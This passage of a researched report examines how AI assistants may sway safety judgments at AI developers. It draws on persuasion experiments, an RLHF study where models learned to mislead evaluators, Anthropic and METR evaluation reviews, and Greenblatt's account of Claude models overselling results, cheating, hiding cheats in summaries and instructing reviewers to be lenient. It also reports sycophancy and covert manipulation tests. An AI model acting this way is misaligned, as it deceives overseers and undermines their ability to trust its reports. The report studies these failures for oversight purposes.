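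Ordinary help can also be one-sided even when nobody asks for that, although Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chatbot that selected arguments one-sidedly still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. A biased system may also influence people without making any arguments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer and could change their own. They switched about a third of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Using the algorithm increased the bias in people's own judgments. Something similar might happen to an employee who grades test transcripts alongside an assistant that labels them harmless slightly too often.

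A motivated model would resemble the persuaders in these experiments more closely, because it would have a side to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could sway the people who audit it. Developers have tested models' ability to influence people covertly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro covert goals and found that it could change people's beliefs and behaviour, though the results differed between public policy, finance and health.

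If results differ that much between topics, findings about politics may not apply to technical beliefs. A question such as "Did the monitor catch this attempt?" can be answered from the logs, and staff know far more about monitors than most people know about the policies they discuss in a survey. There is some indirect evidence that knowledge helps people resist AI persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. The smaller lead was still substantial, though even the better-informed participants were presumably not specialists.

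The experiments apply best to fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as deciding whether a 95% catch rate is high enough or how a model specification should balance honesty against kindness. These judgments are more like forming a political opinion. Models already have some input on such questions, since Anthropic has asked Claude for feedback on its constitution.

Many of the people who make safety decisions may use the same assistant. An assistant with a slant of its own pushes them all the same way, whereas a sycophantic one gives different answers to colleagues who disagree, which they may notice. Suppose nine reviewers vote on a release, and each independently has a 45% chance of voting for it. A majority will approve it about 38% of the time. If the assistant raises each reviewer's chance by ten percentage points, to 55%, that rises to about 62%. Jakesch and colleagues found the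 same ten-point difference between people who wrote with the favourable assistant and people who wrote alone. Real reviewers talk to one another, so their votes would not be independent. But if all nine had drafted their comments with the same model, a near-unanimous vote could give an executive false confidence.

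## Whether experts notice when AI help misleads them

Most people in the experiments on flattery and persuasion knew little about the subjects they discussed. A developer's staff are specialists, who can still accept wrong answers, though they might be expected to notice bad help. Even specialists who catch most wrong answers can misjudge how much the assistant is helping.

### Misjudging AI's effect on one's own work

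Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 experienced programmers. On average, they had contributed to their open-source projects for five years. They listed real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly all of the 246 tasks whether the programmer could use AI. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor. Becker and colleagues defined AI's effect as:

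(average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. The 54 machine-learning specialists, some from leading AI companies, predicted a saving of 38%, and the 34 economists predicted 39%.

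The programmers could tell a long task from a short one, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They kept fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They noticed many bad outputs but still overrated the help, perhaps because a programmer does each task only once, with AI or without, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

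AI probably no longer slows these programmers down. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) paid ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones to work on more than 800 tasks that they had chosen themselves. AI cut the returning programmers' time by an estimated 18% and the new ones' by 4%, though both margins of error included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Without a reliable measurement of AI's effect, the follow-up cannot show whether programmers have become better at judging it.

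Some specialists may have learned to distrust their impressions. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work in March 2026 twice as valuable as it would otherwise have been, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR tentatively attributes this to their knowledge of the earlier gap between impressions and measurements. But the survey did not measure the true value, so the staff may have been more accurate or may have overcorrected.

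These impressions can directly affect a safety judgment, such as whether Anthropic has reached its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Staff who overestimated AI's help would place the company closer to that threshold than it was, which is an error on the cautious side. It would be more dangerous if staff also misjudged how AI affects the quality of their work. An evaluation lead who writes a test report with an assistant can't compare it with the one she would have written alone.

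Records of output don't rely on people's impressions, which can be wrong, but someone still has to interpret them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that AI-written code is no more verbose than older code, but in Becker's trial, programmers who could use AI produced 47% more lines for each hour a task was forecast to take. Kwa also discloses that the only other check on his mathematics came from Claude, Anthropic's own model, and not from a second person.

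### Wrong answers that win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a model on people's ratings. A program learns to predict the ratings, and the model learns to give answers that the program scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot.

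In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct decisions.

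| Task | What the training rewarded | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

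Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often. In the first version of the reading task, evaluators' judgments were less accurate than random guessing. Evaluators had not become lazier, as the programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

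The programming task shows how training can fit a model to its reviewers' habits. In a pilot, students wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests in their collection. The trained model's wrong programs often passed the evaluators' tests too, although it had not been trained on them. One such program passed 26.8% of the collection's tests but all of its evaluators' tests. It would have had only about a 2% chance of passing three tests drawn at random from the collection. The trained model's programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that the students looked for first.

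Automatic detection did not help much either. A detector that reads a model's internal signals did little better than guessing on the models in this study, although it had been almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A developer therefore cannot assume that a tool built to catch sabotage will catch errors that ordinary training has made convincing.

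Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training does this. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the training software had cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the answers was never given the passage, so the model could hardly learn to answer correctly but could still learn to sound right.

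Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the reading task with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text may therefore not fully explain the original result. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters also lack the time to check long texts.

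The replication covered one of the three versions and did not include human evaluators. It weakens the claim that standard training misleads people by the amounts in the table, though Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problems, and a limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code. The evidence about the evaluators is stronger. They approved more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained, whatever made those answers convincing.

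The evaluators in the reading task also had the full passage in front of them. It was about 5,000 tokens long and would take perhaps 15 minutes to read, but they had three minutes. The answer key came from people with no time limit, so the questions were answerable. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or compare novices with experts, so their study does not show how much extra time or skill would have helped. A developer's staff would usually have more than three minutes, but a safety report can also be much longer than the passage.

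### Reviewers who had already studied the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. They were unusually well prepared to judge them because they had spent months on the same questions.

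The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. In the paper on tables, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap" and likened it to proof by example. An agent could easily make the same mistake in safety research. It might try six ways to provoke a model into misbehaving, fail each time and report that the model does not misbehave.

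Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the agents' records. The agents had dropped their more exciting claims when early tests gave evidence against them, though those tests were often too small to be conclusive. Looking for fabricated data would not have revealed the papers' flaws.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One external reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. A manager who read only those reports could have formed a better impression of the work than the full set of reviews supported.

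The experiment is encouraging, but it was an easy test for experts. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The papers were also plainly poor. David Africa, the other reviewer, found the writing "dense and heavily hedged", a warning sign that would be missing from a fluent but wrong argument. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, with only two papers, both bad, they cannot tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected anything. The same is true of the human reviewers. A harder test would include good papers and papers with one well-hidden mistake.

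A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced similar failings, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. Before the experiment, they asked twelve of their collaborators what to expect. Ten correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid. Eleven answered a question about technical faults, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents solved all but one of their technical problems. Experts with such expectations might spend their time checking the code, which was sound, and have less time to check the conclusions.

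Reviewers who have already formed a view may be hard to persuade. AAAI, another large AI conference, supplied AI reviews of submitted papers alongside the human ones. In a survey described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 13.8% of respondents, who included authors as well as committee members, said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. The true share who were influenced could be higher, since people who wrote with a slanted assistant seldom noticed the slant. The survey does not show whether those who changed their minds were right to do so.

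### When there is more to review

Nguyen and Africa each had one paper to judge, but an engineer at a company that relies on coding agents may have a queue of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before a company adopts them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

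The company roughly met its target in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

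People reviewed more pull requests in total after the change. For every 100 pull requests before it, there were about 310 afterwards, and the number with a reviewer's comments rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get from first review to adoption. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers' total attention seems to have stayed about the same while the amount of work to review grew.

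It is unclear whether less checking did any harm. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the code had become more reliable, less checking might have been reasonable. He et al. read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects.

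Such defects would be especially likely to go unnoticed in safety software. If a monitor stops recording one kind of tampering, it produces fewer alerts, which looks like good news. There are no customer complaints to prompt someone to reverse the change, as there would be if a payment system broke. The company in this study sells customer-support software and does not develop frontier models, but AI developers have the same imbalance between writing and reading code, and Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges.

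### What helps an expert catch an error

Experience probably helps people notice when AI misleads them. He and colleagues cite research finding that the ability to evaluate, debug and check AI output is concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens the gap between them and beginners. They also cite a field experiment in which professional knowledge workers' performance dropped on tasks beyond the model's abilities, and research suggesting that long reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to check it. An expert's advantage may therefore shrink if she stops doing the work herself.

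Whether experts notice also depends on how much time they have and how they use it. In the invented release decision, an assistant persuaded the evaluation lead that a timeout had spoiled twelve test runs. She could have learned otherwise by checking the logs for an hour or two. With only ten minutes, she would have been much like Wen's evaluators, who had the passage but no time to read it. More time would help less if she spent it rereading the assistant's explanation. Similarly, the programming students wrote extra tests of the usual kind but still approved more faulty programs.

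The logs also gave her ground truth, meaning something to check the answer against. Many safety judgments have none. For example, no log records whether a monitor that catches 93% of staged attempts would catch as many real ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to survive in hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks like this one. Becker's programmers could check whether their code worked, and they rejected much of it. But they couldn't check how long they would have needed without AI, and they misjudged that time.

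With a view of her own, the evaluation lead would have had a reason to question the timeout. Nguyen knew from months of work how many other signals the agent could have tried, but a reader new to the subject might have mistaken the same few failures for a thorough search. An independent view protects an expert less once the assistant knows it, because a sycophantic assistant may agree with it. If the view is wrong, the expert may reject good advice.

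Knowing what to look for is the most specialised kind of protection and perhaps the quickest to go out of date. Wen's students knew the common mistakes in Python programs, but the trained model made fewer of them. Someone who learned in 2024 to distrust an assistant's arithmetic might now find no mistakes in it and trust the conclusion as well. For the twelve odd runs, it would have helped to know one narrow fact, that a timeout in the test software doesn't always invalidate the run. An engineer who had debugged that software would probably know this, but a more senior colleague who had never used it might not.

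## Documented cases inside AI developers

In early 2026, Anthropic staff tested Claude Opus 4.6 with help from the model itself. They worked under several conditions that make errors hard to catch. They had little time, a lot of code to check, and tests that were becoming too easy for the model.

A case like this shows that staff were exposed to a model's influence, because they relied on its output while forming a safety judgment, but it does not show that the output changed their judgment. Showing that would require evidence of what the same people would have concluded without the model, perhaps from a record of their earlier opinion or from colleagues who worked unaided. Experimenters arrange such comparisons, but companies preparing a release seldom have a reason to do so.

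### A model that debugged its own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that staff used the model extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model in this position could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities. It expects hurried teams to be tempted to accept code changes they don't fully understand.

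Anthropic nonetheless thought the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6. It believed its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. It was also monitoring the risk and developing mitigations.

This reply addresses a motivated model but not sycophancy or honest mistakes. An assistant with no goals of its own could still agree too readily that a broken grader caused a surprising score, or wrongly blame the score on a real but harmless fault, like the timeout in the hypothetical release decision.

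A fault at any stage of an evaluation can change the score. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a low score is reassuring, so the worst faults make the model look less capable than it is. Anthropic found problems with grading and the format of submissions. It thought these had not affected its overall assessment of the model, partly because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best result.

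Repeated runs are a good defence against random faults. Suppose three of the 30 runs deserve a score above the danger threshold, and a fault wrongly fails half of all runs. The chance that it fails all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so at least one will usually be scored correctly. But if the grader rejects the format that the model's best solutions use, it will fail all three, and increasing the number of runs to 300 would not help.

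Some of the scores were close to their thresholds. On one set of AI research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, and a score below 0.6 would have counted as strong evidence that it could not do an entry-level researcher's job. A fault that lowered the score by just over 2% would have put it below that threshold. This probably would not have changed the decision to release the model, because most of the automated tests of research ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6 and Anthropic no longer relied on them to rule out danger.

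The errors that Anthropic later corrected were small. In March, the company lowered two scores on a web-search test by about a quarter of a percentage point each, after an improved detector found cheating that the original had missed. The correction notes do not link these errors to code that Claude had debugged, but the errors show that a fault in evaluation software can go unnoticed until after a release.

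Anthropic disclosed heavy exposure in this case, but its account of the practice does not identify any result that Claude's work changed or any employee who changed their mind.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company held a 24-hour internal alignment review before it gave staff wide access to an early version in February. It had not done this for any earlier model. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage internal systems. A day of testing probably reveals less about whether a model's advice is misleading, since a bad recommendation may take weeks to come to light.

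### Evaluators from the same model family

Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of dangerous goals is less reassuring because it used its own models for part of the search, and they may have the same blind spots as the model they evaluate. The statement is also less reassuring if the model under test helped repair the software that produced the evidence.

Some evidence points the other way. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried having Claude compare models' performance across all the tests of autonomous ability. Claude found that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly used solutions that the instructions forbade in two parts of a test on speeding up low-level code. It also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes kept changing a working solution until it had introduced a bug.

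A Claude model can expose another Claude model's cheating, at least when the cheating breaks a written rule. The evidence for this is weaker because Anthropic's staff had already found the same behaviour in Opus 4.5 by reading transcripts themselves. A harder test of Claude as an evaluator would use a flaw that people had found but that no written rule covers, such as an overly generous interpretation of a result.

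Anthropic also brought in outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Outsiders are less likely to share the developer's assumptions. But they help less if they use Claude for their own analysis, as METR's Thomas Kwa did when he had it check his mathematics.

### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's finding about the research ability of Opus 4.6 depended mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, because most of the automated tests had been exhausted. The company's AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The survey asked whether better tools and software around the model could let it replace such a researcher within three months.

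| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted the five people whose first answers implied a more capable model. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reports that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then stated that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

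METR saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR did not think that justified counting them as a no. METR listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but left it out of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

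The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who each put it at 1%, although a company should treat those situations very differently. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

Another problem was that Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied higher risk. For example, one in five respondents might change their answer after a conversation, whichever answer they had given. If Anthropic had spoken to all 16, about two of the eleven sceptics would then have switched to a higher-risk answer and one of the other five would have become a sceptic, leaving about ten sceptics. Speaking only to the five would leave twelve. The total would be too reassuring even if every individual correction was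 right. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it noted that people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than on a form.

The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff were told at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR treated the wording and the small sample as minor issues. If the 16 had been a random sample and none had thought replacement likely, as many as about one in six of all staff could still have thought so, at the 95% confidence level.

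More basically, METR doubted whether people can judge such things at all, because the programmers in its own trial had badly misjudged AI's effect on their work. The staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between jobs, because Anthropic had deliberately included people who were not heavy users. But staff who disagree this much about the present may not be a good guide to what the model could do in three months.

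METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

Claude's influence on these judgments is hard to identify. The 16 had used the model, and its output must have shaped their impressions of it. If it made its work look better than it was, they would have overestimated its ability, which is an error on the cautious side. At least some of the five changed their answers, which is a documented shift in a safety judgment. But the change followed a message from a colleague, and developers' staff can skew one another's judgments without a model's influence.

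The finding probably had little effect on what Anthropic did. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to apply a certain level of security, which it already did for Opus 4.6, and make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it made a similar case anyway in a sabotage risk report. If the survey was wrong, the main consequence was that the model went on sale a few days before Anthropic published that report.

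METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers, for instance if people still chose the direction and models did everything else. In April, Anthropic instead assessed whether Mythos Preview would compress two years of progress into one, a threshold closer to METR's concern. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

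### Work that looks better than it is

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He based it mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often oversold their results, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not. On very hard tasks, they often cheated without making this clear. On some kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

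Greenblatt had several AI runs working in parallel to raise a score, then asked a model to describe their approaches and merge them. One approach had a much better score than it deserved because it was blatantly cheating. The model's summary contained enough information for a careful reader to work this out but did not flag it, so Greenblatt spent time merging and tuning a mixture that included the cheat. When he asked the model about cheating, it identified the problem immediately.

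This is better evidence of influence than anything in Anthropic's account of its evaluation software. Greenblatt is an expert, he acted on a misleading summary, and he knows he would have acted differently if it had mentioned the cheating. But he lost only some time, and he does not work at a developer, where a similar omission could matter more. Greenblatt also had a model build a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps of reasoning, but one of the intermediate answers appeared in the questions. The model showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment and pointed out the flaw only when he asked if there were any issues. An evaluation team that did not ask would have had a flawed test with no obvious sign of the problem.

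Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed on tasks that graders could not check well, and that they picked up a loose collection of habits that help them appear successful. He does not think they intend to sabotage anything. This behaviour falls somewhere between an honest mistake and a motivated act. The developer did not intend the tendency, which systematically favours the model's own work but doesn't require a plan.

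When Greenblatt had separate copies of the model review its work, they gave him a reasonable picture in straightforward cases. They missed cheating much more often when he did not tell them what kind to look for, and even when he did, an exaggerated write-up sometimes convinced them. When a model launched its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that made the review less critical. Runs in which the model cheated accomplished less than honest runs but could look better to a reviewer, so a high rating was sometimes a poor sign of progress.

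That last problem gets worse when a team picks the best-looking of many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of cheating, and a cheating attempt always looks best. With one attempt, the chance of choosing a cheat is 10%. With eight, it is:

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

If one in ten agents cheats and cheating agents always write the most impressive reports, a team that asks eight agents to improve a monitor and keeps the version with the most impressive report would adopt a fake improvement more than half the time. The actual rate would be lower, because cheating agents' reports don't always look best.

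Greenblatt acknowledges that his way of working probably makes these failures more common. He gives agents very hard tasks, lets them run for a long time without supervision, and often chooses work that is difficult to check. People who work closely with a model on ordinary programming should see much less of this. He thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. But many safety judgments are tasks on which even human experts often disagree, and he thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks of that kind.

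### Why company employees might think their models are well aligned

Greenblatt wrote his essay partly because many people, especially employees of AI companies, seem to believe that current models are really trying to do what they are supposed to do. He has no survey to support this and admits it isn't easy to tell what people believe. He also found the models much less well behaved than he would have expected from reading Anthropic's system cards.

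If company employees do hold this belief, it may be because they mostly use models for the kind of work on which the models behave well, in which case the belief is accurate for that work. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic has also tuned its models to its own tests and its staff's experience, and that commercial incentives or other biases may play a part. Another possible explanation, and the most relevant to this report, is that models that oversell their work also make themselves seem more trustworthy. Nobody has determined how much each explanation contributes, so the belief is not evidence that Claude has persuaded Anthropic's staff of anything.

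Responding to the essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company defended sometimes calling current models "pretty aligned." He accepted that they perform below their potential on tasks that are hard to evaluate and mislead users about what they have done, but said they do not appear to scheme, seek power across many situations or strategically undermine their training. A few years ago, he expected some of this behavior from models this capable, and he thinks many others did too. He considers the failures in the essay less alarming because they come from learned habits and are easier to detect.

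Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including that models will generally admit to a mistake when asked directly. He drew a weaker conclusion because he had not expected scheming at this stage. Looking back, he estimated that he would have given models at the level of Mythos Preview only about a 2% chance of scheming. Its absence should therefore reassure him much less than someone who had expected it. Both men also agreed that current models are not aligned well enough to take over alignment research, so their dispute is partly about what "aligned" should mean.

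The employee's comment also shows that a critic with different experience of the same models changed his mind. He first wrote that he had not personally underrated the importance of these failures. He later crossed that out and added that he probably had underrated it until he read an early draft of the essay. He already knew that models sometimes behaved this way, but after reading the draft he thought it happened more often than he had believed. Greenblatt says he wrote the essay with more help from Opus 4.6 than he normally uses, so Claude may have had a small part in making an employee of its own developer more worried.

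Another commenter wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something, saw a test fail and claimed, almost always without checking, that the test had already been failing before its change. This habit would be a particular problem in evaluation software, and an engineer with a deadline might well believe the claim. This is one person's experience, and Anthropic has since released several newer models, but Anthropic's staff had used Opus 4.6 to repair its own tests.

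### Claude's review of a report on Claude

Anthropic gave Claude a more visible role in its August 2026 risk report by printing Claude's review of the report. The review disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about the misalignment rating. This was useful to readers, who might otherwise have assumed that staff agreed on it. An assistant that was sycophantic toward the company would more likely have left the disagreement out.

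The disclosure does not show that the review influenced the rating, since the staff already had their argument before Claude described it. Finding out whether Claude changed anyone's mind would require comparing drafts from before and after the review, or asking the people who took part. The review is also less independent than an outsider's would be, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and presumably decided what it could read, and the report concerns the risk from models of the same family.

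Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has the authority to request an external review of the risk report. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report, and he wants it to do so next time at the very least. METR's review of the February report suggests that outside review can be useful, since METR found and publicly reported that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. But METR published under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic neither used the veto nor removed any text.

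### The constitution and strategic advice

Claude's constitution sets the standard for later tests of behaviour. In it, Anthropic reports that it sought structured feedback from several Claude models, made some changes in response and wrote replies to the main points. The models' output therefore affected the text, which goes beyond mere exposure. This does not show that the models misled anyone. Their suggestions may have been good, and an author can accept better wording without changing any belief about safety.

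Claude's criticism of its constitution is more informative than its approval because criticism is more surprising, though it could still be a side effect of training. Anthropic explains in the Mythos Preview system card that the later stages of training aim to make the model behave according to the constitution's values. A model trained this way will probably approve of the document whether or not it is wise. Anthropic recognises this and does not treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that it got the constitution right.

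Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of internal use contain little information about how often managers ask AI models for advice on strategy, but there is more evidence about how good that advice would be. In the survey on Opus 4.6, staff said the model had a persistent weakness in understanding the organisation's priorities when it had to make trade-offs. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to test whether the model could help with biological weapons, and they reported sycophancy, overconfidence, invented citations and poor judgment about which ideas were worth pursuing. Those failings contributed to the conclusion that the model was safe enough to release, but they would be a problem in an assistant that advises the company on its own research.

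Redwood Research's essay includes a second-hand report that comes closer to steering. Greenblatt had heard that an earlier Anthropic model sometimes invented bad reasons why a particular line of safety research would not help, apparently because it disliked that kind of research. He could not reproduce this in a quick attempt with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If the report is accurate, a researcher who asked that model which project to drop could have received arguments that reflected the model's preferences rather than the projects' merits. Greenblatt does not mention anyone who took the model's advice.

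### LaMDA and GPT-4o

The clearest case of a model changing an employee's mind is also one of the earliest. In 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began testing LaMDA, a conversational language model, for discriminatory and hateful speech. After many conversations, he came to believe it was sentient. He also told The Washington Post, which published his story in June 2022, that LaMDA had changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

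Lemoine wanted Google to act on his belief, for instance by asking for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. He sent executives a document that included an edited interview with the model. Near the start of the interview, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed. A sycophantic model would have given that answer whether or not it was sentient. Google similarly said that LaMDA tended to go along with leading questions.

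Google's ethicists and engineers reviewed Lemoine's claim that the model was sentient and told him the evidence did not support it. The company put him on leave after he shared confidential material with outsiders, and dismissed him in July. By his own account his judgment had shifted, but Google's decisions about the model did not reflect his view. His colleagues could examine the claim without having had his conversations with the model, and they had no deadline that depended on agreeing with him. They may also have found the claim easier to reject because a finding of sentience would have been very inconvenient for Google.

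OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update had done well in the company's automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The testers had no measurement to support their doubts, and OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28, and in an account published in early May it called the release "the wrong call".

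The update influenced the release decision without having to persuade the people who made it. Users liked the update, their approval improved the metrics, and OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than its testers' views. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it thought this might have weakened the influence that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' approval could therefore make the model more flattering during training and then count in its favour when the company decided whether to release it.

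This is influence on a release decision, and OpenAI itself documented it unusually well. The influence did not depend on executives talking to the model, so training them to resist flattery would have made no difference. Always trusting employees who disagree with the company would have been right about GPT-4o but wrong about LaMDA. The testers' doubts came from using GPT-4o and looking for problems, whereas Lemoine's belief came largely from LaMDA's statements about itself. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let doubts like the testers' block a release even when the metrics looked good.

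## Ways to keep human safety judgments independent

A company can protect human judgment at the last step by letting testers' doubts block a release, as OpenAI decided to do after GPT-4o. It can also protect that judgment earlier, when an employee first asks an assistant what a test result means.

### Writing down a judgment first

In the invented release decision, the evaluation lead could have written "probably real misses, 60% sure" beside the twelve unusual runs before asking the assistant about them. She would then have had a view of her own, and could have seen afterwards how far the assistant had moved it.

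Researchers call a step like this a *cognitive forcing function*. It interrupts a person's first reaction and makes them analyse the problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

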